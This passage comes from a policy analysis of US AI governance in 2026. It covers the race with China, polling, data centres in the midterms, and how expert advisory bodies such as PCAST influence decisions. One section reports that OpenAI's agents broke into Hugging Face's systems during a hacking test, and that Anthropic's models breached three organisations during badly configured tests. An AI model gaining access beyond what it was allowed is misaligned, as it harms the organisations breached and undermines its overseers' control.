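Jay Clayton, the task force's leader, told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high", Hindustan Times reported. He argued that falling behind would increase the risks from America's adversaries, and that being first would help the country deal with them. He later listed Russia, Iran and North Korea alongside China as rivals to stay ahead of, according to Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race*. Of the four, only China has models close to the American frontier, so it accounts for nearly all of q.

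Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the task force, said in October that there was "no magical kill switch" that would stop adversaries if the United States slowed down, MeriTalk reported. This is mainly a claim about r, since the danger would remain if others carried on. But he also said companies must test their products before release, and he wanted the government to be able to check their safety claims.

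Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has put the argument most strongly. In June he called China getting ahead the biggest risk America faced on AI (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In September he said there would be "no day after tomorrow" if China won (*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026). Taken literally, this makes V infinite, so even a one-day delay would be a mistake if it helped China at all.

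The US administration doesn't act as though losing the AI race with China would end everything. In June it kept two of Anthropic's models off the market for a time. It has also licensed some sales of advanced chips to China, including Nvidia's H200, according to VOA. A government that feared total defeat would be unlikely to sell its rival the means to catch up, unless it thought the sales would keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology.

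One good reply to Clayton is that the lead is valuable partly because it gives the country time to manage AI's risks. Fist and colleagues want to extend America's lead over China partly for this reason. On this view, a country can use some of its lead to work on safety. If the lead is about four months, a 30-day review would use roughly a quarter of it. Fist and colleagues are not sure that slowing down would be worth it, and they fear that the government would regulate badly, but they want it to prepare the option of slowing down now.

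Another reply, made in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), is that racing makes opponents more likely to race too. If that is right, going faster could shorten America's lead instead of protecting it. The paper disputes a view common among people who favour racing, that countries face a prisoner's dilemma in which each does better by speeding up, no matter what the other does. It also argues that a racing country gives up safety for speed, and that the benefits of winning may be smaller than they look.

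Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that self-interest could drive countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence. A country gains nothing by being the first to build a system that it can't control. But this reasoning holds only if leaders on both sides believe that they would lose control. A leader who thinks the other side doubts that risk has a reason to keep going.

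Rivalry is a strong argument against a long pause by one country alone. It is a much weaker argument against a short review or an outside audit, which might shorten a lead of months by a few weeks. It also gives little reason to reject a pause that the United States and China could both verify, though they have so far agreed on much less than that.

### What the public fears

In late September 2026, 64 percent of American adults thought AI was developing too quickly and 8 percent thought it was developing too slowly. Most Democrats (76 percent) and Republicans (54 percent) chose "too quickly". These results come from a poll of 2,140 people by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation, reported in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026).

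The same respondents did not share the White House's priorities. In *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report that about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly under half said so about competing with China. Two-thirds disapproved of how Trump was handling AI, but 39 percent of adults trusted neither party to do a good job.

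People worry more about ordinary harms than about extinction. In an October poll for ABC News and the Washington Post, 73 percent saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computers, 65 percent saw a high risk of it eliminating many jobs, and 33 percent saw a high risk of it causing human extinction. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* also reported that 57 percent thought AI was bad for society, though half thought it was good for them personally. A leader could respond to most of these fears with cyber defence and help for workers, without delaying any frontier models.

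In the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *AJC poll* (2026), nearly seven in ten likely Georgia voters, including 61 percent of Republicans, said the government should do more to regulate AI instead of leaving companies to regulate themselves. However, voters who support regulation in a poll may care much more about other issues on election day.

### Data centres and the November midterms

Data centres are more visible to the public than the training of frontier models, and people may blame them for their electricity bills. In May, Gallup found that seven in ten Americans opposed building an AI data centre in their own community. After years of attracting data centres with tax breaks, state lawmakers began to restrict them at a record pace.

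Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November, by 256 seats to 169 in the House and 55 to 44 in the Senate, according to *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026), published three weeks later by the law firm WilmerHale. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that Democrats who took hard-line positions on data centres also won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia.

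It is hard to tell how much AI contributed. In an NBC exit poll, 23 percent of voters called data centres crucial to their vote for Congress and another 33 percent called them a major factor. But voters worried more about the economy, fuel prices, corruption and the state of democracy, according to Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers*. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that most Republican voters also opposed a new data centre nearby, yet they mostly voted for Republican candidates.

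Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) rated members of Congress on their AI records and found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by then were "boosters" of the technology. That figure means little without knowing how many of the Republicans who kept their seats were also boosters, and the party did badly almost everywhere. Voters also approved most of the local proposals to restrict data centres, but the Cato Institute points out that 21 of the successful ones were in Ohio, and that they ranged from outright bans to zoning rules.

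Campaign groups that favour faster AI development struggled to turn their spending into victories, according to *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026). Senator Darlene Graham of South Carolina, for example, received $4.5 million from AI donors but lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline".

Public anger changed at least one leader's policy before the election. Governor Greg Abbott of Texas had said his state would be the "epicenter of AI development", but in 2026 he announced that it would stop issuing new permits for data centres. The campaign group Public Citizen found that the state was still issuing some. Abbott lost to an opponent who had called the halt a pause "in name only".

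Trump did not change course after the election, and three days later he wrote that he supported the technology "100%", according to the Korean news report *트럼프 "초지능은 황금. 100% 지지"…민주發 AI 규제론 견제* (이, 2026). He had already promised to become "Mr. Veto" if his party lost (Giella, 2026, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*). WilmerHale estimates that overriding a veto would take about 34 House Republicans and 12 Republican senators, even if every Democrat voted to override. Trump also can't run for president again, so he has less to fear from voters than members of Congress do.

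His administration has tried to reduce the anger without slowing development. In March, seven large technology companies signed a voluntary pledge to pay for the power their data centres need, so that households would not have to. The pledge addresses one real complaint but not the dangerous capabilities of AI. Blocking data centres is a crude way to address those capabilities, because it holds back harmless uses of AI along with risky research. Fist and colleagues argue that governments should prepare more precise measures now, partly because such broad bans may come.

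### Did the shocks of summer 2026 matter more than advice?

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a test of the agents' hacking ability. Later that month Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had trained models at OpenAI before joining Anthropic in May, announced his resignation and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives".

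At least 22 elected leaders, mostly Democrats, replied to Coxon's post within 24 hours with calls for legislation, according to *The 2028 Democratic Hopefuls on AI and Data Centers* (2026), a partisan newsletter. Advisory reports rarely get such a quick response. But a politician gives up nothing by posting on social media, and several of those who replied may run for president.

Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed two AI safety bills the day after Coxon resigned. The state legislature must have passed them before the resignation, so Coxon could have affected only the timing and publicity of the signing. On 18 September Newsom ordered officials to speed up the two laws and to explore requiring a "kill switch" for the most advanced models. By then Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for slower development, and Pete Buttigieg, a possible rival for the presidency, had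 gone on television to demand a kill switch. It is impossible to say which of them influenced Newsom.

In Congress, the shocks drew attention to ideas that specialists had already developed. Lawmakers introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act in June, a month before the attack on Hugging Face made the bill easier to explain. It would require companies to report certain dangerous behaviour even in models they use only internally.

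Trump's response was more limited. On 14 September he called fears about AI "a hoax". Over the next five weeks he signed a voluntary safety accord with the companies and created the task force, which discussed no new laws or rules at its first meeting, NDTV reported. The incidents probably helped persuade him to be seen doing something, though the approaching election would explain that too. They did not change his administration's main argument, which Bessent made in June and repeated in September.

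The toughest American action against particular models in 2026, the June export controls on Anthropic, came before any of these shocks. The summer's events seem to have influenced governors and members of Congress more than reports had, but private advice from people Trump trusted probably influenced him more than either the events or the reports.

Shocks are also an unreliable guide to danger. In November, outages and attacks disrupted Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration and CNN. They increased public concern about AI, although the administration insisted the incidents were not connected. A leader who waits for a dramatic event may react to one that had little to do with AI, and miss a serious test result that got no attention.

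### The case for speed and the case for delay

Supporters of rapid AI development don't usually claim that AI is harmless. Trump called it "almost completely good" in November but added that "we have to watch it". Clayton compares AI to aviation, where he says the United States promoted the technology and its safety at the same time. He argues that consumer-protection and product-liability laws already cover many of the harms, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*. He thinks a pause would leave the same dangers in the world while hostile governments moved ahead, and that the country with the best AI systems would be best able to defend itself against everyone else's.

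Supporters of delay think the comparison with aviation fails because its regulators learned from crashes. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, says the companies admit that there is "a good chance that human life ends" if they succeed, and compares their work to Russian roulette. Amodei has put the chance that AI's future goes very badly at one in four. If that were the chance of harm in the example, delay would be worthwhile unless it raised a rival's chance of taking the lead by more than 32.5 percentage points. But his estimate covers the whole future of AI, not the release of one model.

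Waiting for better evidence may also make the problem harder. Nat Purser, who works for a group that supports compulsory audits, told the Associated Press that models become harder to oversee, and their behaviour harder to understand, as they grow more powerful. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November that he found it hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they are. People who expect such systems soon see no value in a country's lead if its government loses control of the systems built there.

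In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator has clear rules in place. The campaign group Irreplaceable, inspired by the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s, wants to halt all frontier development. Its director, Phil Aroneanu, says a pause would give Congress time to write good laws. But Congress can't stop developers in China, so supporters of an American pause have to persuade the Chinese government to pause too, or show that American companies are far enough ahead to pause without losing their lead.

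## How advice becomes a decision, or fails to

Advisers who want to slow or speed up AI development need someone in office to act on their recommendations. That person may be a president, a legislator who copies a paragraph into a bill, or an official who attaches a condition to a grant. Most research on how advice leads to decisions comes from health and science policy, where governments have taken formal advice for much longer than they have on AI.

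### Routes into policy

Advice is easiest to trace when advisers write a recommendation in words that a ministry or legislature can use, and busy officials copy them. A congressional commission on AI and national security worked this way until it closed in 2021, publishing draft legislation with its proposals. Christensen (2022), in *Studying expert influence*, suggests finding copied passages with software similar to a plagiarism detector. He warns that the copied text may be only background, and that officials sometimes reproduce a proposal in order to reject it.

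Advisers can also work through a funding agency, as the biologists who wanted rules for gene splicing did. This requires no new law, but the rules apply only to people who want government funding.

A law can also require an official to respond to advice. Under Britain's Climate Change Act of 2008, an independent committee recommends a limit on the country's emissions for each five-year period, and a minister who sets a different limit must publish the reasons. Governments adopted the recommended limit for each of the first six periods. They have been slower to adopt the policies needed to stay within those limits, and the committee cannot impose those policies itself.

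Other advisers rely on speaking privately with the leader. According to a legend recounted in Nature (2024), Solly Zuckerman, Britain's first government chief scientific adviser, would arrive at Downing Street in a crisis, give his opinion and leave no sign that he had been involved. Private advice is quick and can be blunt, but nobody outside the room can later check what the adviser said or whether it was right.

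Publication helps advisers reach people other than the leader. In 2015 PCAST, the president's science council, recommended letting Americans buy basic hearing aids over the counter. Two senators sponsored a bill to allow it, and Congress passed the measure in 2017. The Food and Drug Administration issued the necessary rule in 2022, more than five years after the president who appointed the council had left office.

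### Where advice gets lost

Governments can avoid unwelcome advice by not asking for it. The Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), which advises British ministers in a crisis, meets only when the government wants evidence. Later in the Covid-19 pandemic it went months without meeting, apparently because of a "lack of demand" from ministers, according to *From evidence to advice in France, Germany, and the UK*, by Jarman, Falkenbach and colleagues. In President Trump's first term, the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) had no members for more than two years, and he never met those eventually appointed.

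A government can also ask its advisers narrow questions. Susan Michie, a behavioural scientist who served on one of SAGE's supporting groups, told Nature that the group could only answer policymakers' questions and did not hear whether its answers had been useful. France's permanent health agencies advised on practical matters such as patient safety, while a defence council that met in secret made most strategic decisions about lockdowns and curfews.

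Advice can arrive too late. Reports from the US National Academies typically took 18 months, and requests for them gradually fell because policymakers couldn't wait that long. During the pandemic, the academies finished some reports in a few weeks. Advisory bodies may also lack the money to work quickly. According to *Public advocates, private advisors* (Evans and Matthews, 2024), a history of PCAST, President Clinton's council was so short of funds that one member, David Shaw, paid for a report on educational technology himself.

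A leader can also receive a report and keep it from everyone else. The first President Bush's PCAST wrote seven reports for him, but the White House published none until a group of publishers sued. It released all seven in December 1992, a month before he left office, so Congress and the press had almost no chance to use them while he was president. Similarly, when the Trump administration ordered a stop to publishing CAISI's reports on leading AI models, officials could still read the findings.

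Leaders sometimes understand advice and reject it. In January 2021 President Macron refused to order a third national lockdown, against the recommendation of the scientific committee he had created. He ordered one about two months later, as infections rose and hospitals filled up. Anyone who compared only the advice and the eventual policy would wrongly conclude that he had followed his scientists.

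Finally, a government can get rid of the advisers. In 2009 the British home secretary dismissed David Nutt, who chaired the advisory council on drugs, after Nutt said publicly that alcohol and tobacco were more harmful than cannabis, ecstasy and LSD. In Poland, 13 of the 17 members of the prime minister's Medical Council resigned in January 2022, complaining that the government ignored their recommendations. A week later the prime minister abolished the council and created another with 29 members.

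*Bespoke scapegoats* (Koppl, Pronin and colleagues, 2023) interprets the Polish change as replacing a troublesome council with a more compliant one. That is plausible, but the new council also had a wider range of members, including experts on the economy and society, and the same study criticises other pandemic councils for being too narrow.

### To decide, to justify and to take the blame

Leaders may use advice to make a decision, to justify one they have already made, or to shift blame if it goes wrong. A single report can serve all three purposes, so it is hard for outsiders to tell why a leader asked for it.

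Evans and Matthews studied practical and symbolic advice at PCAST from 1990 to 2023, using interviews with 19 former members, official documents and archives that included private letters and draft reports. They treated independence, private debate and detailed recommendations as signs of a practical role, and dependence on the president and favourable publicity as signs of a symbolic one. They found both roles under every president.

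The influence of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) depended on the president's attention and the council's resources. Under President Obama, who often attended its meetings, PCAST produced 36 reports and letters containing 440 recommendations. All 46 of its full meetings included a closed session, which Evans and Matthews think allowed more candid debate. But presidents of both parties also appointed famous scientists to show that they took science seriously, whether or not they later listened to them.

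The study gives better evidence of what PCAST did than of what it achieved. Evans and Matthews count a detailed recommendation as a sign of a practical role even if nobody acted on it, and they acknowledge that researchers still need to find out when the council's advice changed policy. Many of their witnesses were describing their own work. Closed meetings are also ambiguous evidence, because a president can use them to hear uncomfortable advice or to steer the advisers.

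PCAST's review of the National Nanotechnology Initiative shows how advice can support a plan that already exists. Federal officials had drafted the programme before Clinton's science adviser asked PCAST to review it in 1999. The council endorsed it and recommended spending some of the money on social and ethical questions. Evans and Matthews call PCAST a catalyst for the initiative, and its endorsement may have helped the plan win support. The council more plausibly influenced the ethics research, unless the officials had already planned to fund it.

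Koppl and colleagues asked why so many governments created new scientific boards for Covid-19 when they already had public health agencies. They argue that voters tend to react more strongly to losses than to gains, so a government in a long crisis wants someone else to take the blame for unpopular measures. Experts at an established agency may contradict a government that blames them. A new board is safer to blame because the government chooses its members, sets their task and can replace them.

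One study compared the United States, Britain, Sweden, Italy, Poland and Uganda, using government records, news reports and published research. Only Sweden created no new board. Its government depended on a fragile agreement between parties and could not easily have appointed a narrow group of advisers. Sweden also had an agency to take the blame, run by experts whom ministers could not simply overrule.

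The theory fits Poland well, but an exploratory study of six countries can suggest an explanation but not confirm it. The study offers little direct evidence of what leaders intended when they created the boards. It also treats President Biden's replacement of Trump's task force as a sign that such bodies are political, though Biden may just have thought he could find better advisers. SAGE is an awkward example of a new board, because it existed before the pandemic and the government only had to activate it.

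Another, less cynical explanation is that existing agencies were too slow. Jarman and colleagues found that France's main public health agency struggled to provide timely figures on infections and deaths in early 2020, and that the prime minister called its data "shallow". They thought Macron might have wanted a new committee to get faster advice as well as to choose his own advisers.

Jarman and colleagues used public records to reconstruct how advice reached governments in France, Germany and Britain. They looked at who served as advisers, whether the public could see the advice, and whom the advisers had to answer to. In all three countries, politicians preferred private advice that suited their immediate needs. The German system was the most independent and open, largely because a law names the Robert Koch Institute, the national public health institute, as the main adviser on infectious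 disease.

They concluded that open and independent advice seemed to contribute more to good policy. The evidence for this is fairly weak, because they did not measure how much each system improved decisions or health, and the three rich democracies also differ in many other ways. Public records also show little about private advice. Jarman and colleagues could see that governments spent heavily on consultants, but usually not what the consultants advised.

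In a 2024 Nature survey of science advice specialists around the world, 78 percent agreed that advisers lack influence in government, and 70 percent said that science advice was not a routine part of government decisions. Yet nearly 60 percent thought their own country had successfully brought science into its pandemic policy. Advisers may matter more in an emergency, when leaders know that they need help.

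The 78 percent figure measures what a group of insiders believed, not how often governments changed course because of an adviser. Nature sent the survey to about 6,000 people, mostly from the mailing list of one international network. Almost 400 replied, and about 325 of them answered the question about influence. The people who replied may have been unusually frustrated, and about half of them worked in research, where they might never see what happens to their advice.

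### Telling influence from coincidence

Advice changed a decision only if it came before the decision, the leader changed course, and no other pressure explains the change equally well. This influence test is deliberately strict because advisers often recommend what a government was going to do anyway, and both the advisers and the government may prefer to give the advice some credit.

Christensen describes a way to collect evidence for such a test. A researcher establishes what the experts and other political actors wanted at the start, whether the experts had access to the decision-makers, how they argued their case, how the decision-makers responded, and how closely the result matched the advice. Interviews help, but participants may overstate the role of experts because they don't want to admit to ignoring the evidence, so documents from the time are a useful check.

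PCAST's 2009 report on the H1N1 flu pandemic shows why the last part of the test matters. Evans and Matthews write that the report led to the creation of a White House office for global health security and biodefence in 2015. The report came first, and the new office departed from earlier policy. But an Ebola epidemic that killed more than 11,000 people had begun in West Africa in the meantime, and it exposed how poorly prepared governments were for outbreaks. The epidemic explains why the office was created in 2015 far better than a six-year-old report does.

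On this evidence, the H1N1 report fails the test, though it might still have supplied ideas that officials used once Ebola made them urgent. A researcher could check whether early plans for the office cited the report, or whether officials remembered relying on it. Without such evidence, the order of events is not enough to credit PCAST.

PCAST's hearing-aid report is stronger evidence that advice can influence a decision. It came before the new law, the rules had been restrictive for decades, and no sudden crisis forced Congress to act. However, the National Academies made a similar recommendation in 2016, and electronics companies wanted to enter the market. PCAST probably helped bring about the change, but Congress might have acted without it.

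The share of recommendations that a government adopts can be even more misleading. Members of France's High Council of Public Health reported that policymakers had used 73 percent of the council's pandemic recommendations. The council mostly answered practical questions from the government, so this figure is less impressive than it looks beside Nature's survey. Officials who ask how to use masks on public transport have probably already decided to do something about masks. A council that challenged the government on lockdowns could have had a much smaller share of its recommendations used and still made more difference.

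Researchers can study many expert commissions at once by counting how often government papers cite their reports, as Christensen and a colleague did for more than 600 commissions. These counts can show which kinds of commissions get officials' attention. But officials may cite a report just to make a decision look scientific, so a citation alone doesn't show that the report influenced the decision.

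The test also misses some real influence. Christensen counts experts as influential if they protect an existing policy from pressure to change it, but keeping a policy involves no departure from an earlier course. An adviser who privately talks a president out of a new weapons programme before it is announced may leave no record. Experts who fail the test may therefore still have had influence that nobody has shown. This is a particular problem for constraining advice, which often succeeds by preventing something from happening.

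### Rules that make advice harder to ignore

Governments can change the rules to make it harder for leaders to suppress advice or choose only friendly advisers. Each of the main proposals addresses a different failure, but a determined leader can get round any of them.

| Rule | What it is meant to prevent | How a leader can get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory publication | Hiding unwelcome advice | Ask for important advice privately |
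| Duty to reply | Ignoring a report | Give a vague answer |
| Recorded dissent | Pretending that experts agree | Appoint people who already agree |
| Fixed terms | Dismissing critics | Abolish the body or wait for terms to end |
| Legislative vetting | Packing a panel with allies | Rely on a loyal majority in the legislature |

Mandatory publication has the most support in the pandemic research. SAGE at first kept its members' names secret, partly to protect them from lobbying. The government later released the names and minutes because its claim to be following the science was hard to believe when the public didn't know who the scientists were. Jarman and colleagues think the benefits of publication probably outweigh the risk of giving fringe views a platform.

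This seems to conflict with Evans and Matthews' argument that privacy helps advisers speak freely. Governments can get most of the benefits of both privacy and publication by letting advisers debate in private and then publishing their conclusions, evidence and disagreements. The harder problem is that publication rules usually cover only official bodies. German government spending on consultants and support services rose by 46 percent in 2020, to €433 million, and a leader who dislikes public advice can consult friends privately instead.

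Publishing advice is more useful when the government must reply to it, because journalists and legislators then have both the advice and the government's reasons for rejecting it. The British climate law is stronger in one respect than the American rule on presidential committees, because the minister must address a specific number, while a president can reply in general terms.

Recorded dissent makes it harder for a leader to blame experts for a decision. Koppl and colleagues argue that advisers are easiest to blame when they seem unanimous, so a published minority opinion gives the public a reason to ask why the leader preferred one group of experts. Recorded dissent can also help a leader who wants to understand a dispute. Marcia McNutt, then president of the US National Academy of Sciences, told Nature that the academies were moving towards presenting the pros and cons of several options,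 because committees sometimes struggled to reach a consensus.

Fixed terms would protect advisers like Nutt, but they would not have saved the Polish council, which the prime minister abolished. A body created by legislation is harder to remove. Permanence may also encourage independence. In 2021 Britain's standing committee on vaccination largely opposed vaccinating children under 16 against Covid-19, even though a recommendation in favour would have been more convenient for the government.

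Koppl and colleagues recommend that legislatures vet the members of new advisory boards, to ensure a broader range of views. They did not test the idea. Vetting would probably help least where the executive already controls the legislature, as a British government with a majority usually does. In a divided system, opponents could block appointments and leave the leader with no formal advisers in an emergency. A legislature could reduce that risk by approving a list of experts in advance, or by letting members start work while it vets them.

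None of these studies compared similar governments with and without each rule, so nobody can say how much any of the rules would change decisions. Publishing advice and requiring the government to reply looks like the best place to start, since it is cheap and leaves the final choice with elected leaders. Governments would have to remove details that could help an attacker from advice about dangerous technology, but they could still publish the main conclusion, how confident the advisers were, and whether anyone disagreed.

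### Do strong advisers weaken democratic control?

In 1989 Margaret Thatcher said that "advisers advise and ministers decide". When Nature asked about this principle, about half of respondents agreed with it and more than a third disagreed. A serious argument for it is that voters can remove a minister but not a scientist, and that scientists have no special authority to decide how much freedom or income people should give up for safety.

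Italy came close to the situation these critics fear. In spring 2020, the government's pandemic decisions matched the advice of its technical committee almost completely, according to research that Koppl and colleagues cite. The committee consisted mainly of medical specialists, and a separate group of economic and social experts had no direct effect on national decrees. Ministers were still legally responsible, but it was hard to distinguish their judgement from the scientists' advice.

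Leaders may still reject advice that has been published and that they have a duty to answer. When Macron rejected a lockdown in January 2021, French voters could find out what his scientific committee had recommended and judge him for refusing. Jarman and colleagues similarly argue that published advice shows voters what a government knew, and how it may have chosen advisers who would say what it wanted to hear.

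Weak advisers can damage democratic control too. A leader who has picked a compliant board can present a political choice as a scientific necessity, and voters then don't know whom to hold responsible. In the most extreme case in the study by Koppl and colleagues, Uganda's government used public health measures as cover for repression in areas where the president's opponents were strong, even though it had several task forces that looked broadly representative.

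Public advice puts pressure on a leader even when it has no legal force. If a president rejects a warning and a disaster follows, opponents will quote the warning for years, but few people will notice the economic growth lost if he accepts it. So he may accept more advice to constrain AI than voters would want. A leader under pressure from industry may have the opposite incentive, and publishing only advice to accelerate AI would strengthen that incentive.

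Governments can partly address this by asking advisers about more than one kind of harm. Jarman and colleagues found that none of the three countries' scientific advice systems covered all the consequences of the disease and of the measures against it. A government could ask one panel about a danger and another about the harm that countermeasures could cause, then publish both panels' advice with a statement of what neither had considered. Ministers would then have to explain how they had weighed the two, a political judgement that is properly theirs to make.

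The objection is strongest when a legislature gives experts the power to decide, for example by letting a regulator block a product. Independent central banks have comparable power over interest rates, and many voters accept it because elected politicians set the goal and can change the law. An expert body with power over dangerous technology would need similar limits, including a narrow task, a right of appeal and a way for the legislature to take the power back.

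## The United States

Since 2018 the American government has taken advice on AI from five official bodies and from David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised President Trump personally. Congress created the first two. The other three depended on a president or a cabinet secretary, who could fill them with allies, leave them idle or close them.

### The National Security Commission on AI

Congress set up the National Security Commission on AI in August 2018 with 15 members. Legislators chose 12 of them, the defence secretary two and the commerce secretary one. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired it, and Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary, was vice chair. Four other members worked for large cloud computing companies: Andy Jassy of Amazon, Safra Catz of Oracle, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Andrew Moore of Google. The commission recommended that the government buy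 more AI, and these members' employers stood to gain if it did.

In its final report, in March 2021, the commission warned that the country was not prepared to defend itself or compete in the age of AI. Most of its advice favored accelerating AI development. Congress often adopted only part of a proposal, so it is hard to count how many became law, but the results of seven prominent ones are clear.

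| Proposal | What happened | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Have the Pentagon's AI centre report to the department's top leaders | Congress required it in January 2021 | Few |
| Give researchers shared computing power | Congress ordered a plan in 2021, and a pilot opened in 2024 | Universities had campaigned for it |
| Subsidise chip factories, with a 40 percent tax credit | A 2022 law provided about $52 billion and a 25 percent credit | A chip shortage and industry lobbying |
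| Join the Netherlands and Japan in denying China advanced chipmaking machines | US controls in 2022; the other two followed in 2023 | Growing rivalry with China |
| Raise civilian AI research spending to $32 billion a year by 2026 | Congress never came close | |
| Open an academy to train technologists for government | Congress did not create it | |
| Create a technology council under the vice president | No president did | |

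Four of the seven became law or export policy, at least in part. Only the smallest of these, the change at the Pentagon, meets the influence test fairly clearly.

The export controls mattered most for AI. The commission wanted the United States to stay two generations ahead of China in chipmaking and named the machines to restrict. Its advice on AI chips was narrower and aimed mainly at stopping buyers from using them for human rights abuses. In October 2022, President Biden's administration went further and blocked sales of the most powerful AI chips to China. Jason Matheny, one of the commissioners, had worked on technology policy in Biden's White House, so he may have brought some of the commission's thinking with him. The commission probably contributed to the controls on chipmaking machines, but it did not propose the ban on chips.

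The commission also recommended some constraints on American weapons. It wanted the government to declare that only a human could authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and Biden's 2022 nuclear review included such a commitment. The advice fails the influence test because this was already the military's practice.

At first the commission met mostly in private. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, sued for access to its records. In December 2019 a federal judge, Trevor McFadden, ruled that the commission was a government agency, so the public could request its documents. In June 2020 he ruled that it was also an advisory committee and had to open its meetings. The commission livestreamed its later meetings, but by then it had sent Congress its first recommendations. Other courts do not have to follow McFadden's rulings, though anyone who sues a newer AI body for its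 records will probably cite them.

### Two bodies under President Biden

The commerce secretary appointed the first 27 members of the National AI Advisory Committee in April 2022. Miriam Vogel, who runs a non-profit concerned with bias in AI, chaired it, and James Manyika of Google was vice chair. In 2023 the committee urged the government to promote a voluntary framework for managing AI risks and to appoint senior officials for responsible AI. That October, Biden ordered federal agencies to appoint chief AI officers.

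The committee gave its advice before the government created the officer posts, but ChatGPT had appeared in the meantime and every part of the government was under pressure to act on AI, so the committee deserves at most part of the credit. Trump kept the officers in 2025 but told them to promote the use of AI, so a post that the committee had wanted partly as a safeguard now serves mainly to speed up adoption.

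Trump can't abolish the committee on his own, because a law provides for it, but he doesn't have to consult it. When his task force wanted a study of AI risk in October 2026, it asked PCAST, the president's science council, instead.

The Department of Homeland Security's AI Safety and Security Board had less legal protection. Secretary Alejandro Mayorkas announced it in April 2024 with 22 members, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Lisa Su of AMD, along with civil rights leaders and the AI scientist Fei-Fei Li. He deliberately left out social media companies, so neither Mark Zuckerberg nor Elon Musk had a seat.

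In November 2024 the department published a voluntary framework that the board had helped to write. It set out what cloud providers, AI developers and the operators of power grids and other infrastructure should each do to keep AI safe. Two months later the new administration dismissed the members of all the department's advisory committees, and the board ended after about nine months. The board fails the influence test because the government never had time to base a decision on its work.

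### David Sacks and the turn towards speed

Trump named Sacks his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency in December 2024. Sacks wanted to regulate AI lightly at home and export American chips widely, so that other countries would build on American technology rather than China's.

Trump revoked Biden's main AI executive order on his first day in office. Sacks agreed with the revocation, but the Republican platform had promised it in July 2024, five months before Sacks was appointed.

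The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 is also weaker evidence of Sacks's influence than it seems. Sacks helped to present it, but the White House science office under Michael Kratsios led the drafting, according to a hearing paper from the House Science Committee (2026). Many of the plan's proposals, such as giving researchers more computing power and improving tests of AI systems, resemble the 89 recommendations a bipartisan group of House members made in December 2024. The plan mostly aimed to accelerate AI development, but it also proposed that federally funded laboratories buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders.

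Chip exports are a better case for Sacks' influence. In April 2025 the administration stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a chip the company had designed to comply with earlier limits. It reversed that decision in July, and in December it allowed sales of the more powerful H200. The Russian-language news site The Insider noted that Sacks had consistently criticised export controls. Observer's *Jensen Huang’s Exit Silences the Loudest Voice in U.S.-China Chip Policy* (2026) partly credits lobbying by Huang, who was not yet on Trump's science council.

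The administration reversed course after Sacks and Huang advised it to allow H20 sales. But Trump was also negotiating with Beijing over rare earths, minerals that American manufacturers need, and his commerce secretary described the sales as part of that bargain. Sacks and Huang may have persuaded Trump that the sales were harmless, or given him an argument for a trade he already wanted to make.

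Sacks also wanted to stop states from regulating AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on such state laws from a budget bill. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and gave Sacks a formal role in carrying out the order. Technology companies had also lobbied to block state laws, so it is hard to say how much Sacks contributed. But his access to the president allowed the effort to continue after the Senate vote.

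News reports conflicted over whether Sacks would remain White House AI adviser after Trump made him co-chair of PCAST in March 2026. A senior White House adviser said he would, according to Fox Business' *Trump names David Sacks co-chair of tech advisory council*. The Daily Signal reported that his White House term was over because he had served the 130 days allowed to a special government employee. The second account fits later descriptions of him as the former AI czar. He still had influence that June, when he was among the people who fought over the export controls on Anthropic's models.

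### Who sits on PCAST

Trump re-created PCAST in January 2025 but appointed nobody from outside the government for 14 months. In early 2026 a group of House Democrats wrote to the White House to ask what the council was doing. In the letter, which Representative Valerie Foushee published, they pointed out that the administration's list of scientific highlights for 2025 did not mention PCAST. The White House's *President Trump Announces Appointments to President's Council of Advisors* (2026) named the first 13 members on 25 March.

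| Main field | Members | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and servers | Jensen Huang (Nvidia), Lisa Su (AMD), Michael Dell (Dell) | 3 |
| Online platforms, software and cloud computing | Mark Zuckerberg (Meta), Sergey Brin (Google), Larry Ellison and Safra Catz (both Oracle) | 4 |
| Technology investment | Marc Andreessen (Andreessen Horowitz), Fred Ehrsam (Paradigm), David Friedberg (The Production Board) | 3 |
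| Nuclear and fusion energy | Jacob DeWitte (Oklo), Bob Mumgaard (Commonwealth Fusion Systems) | 2 |
| University physics | John Martinis (University of California, Santa Barbara) | 1 |

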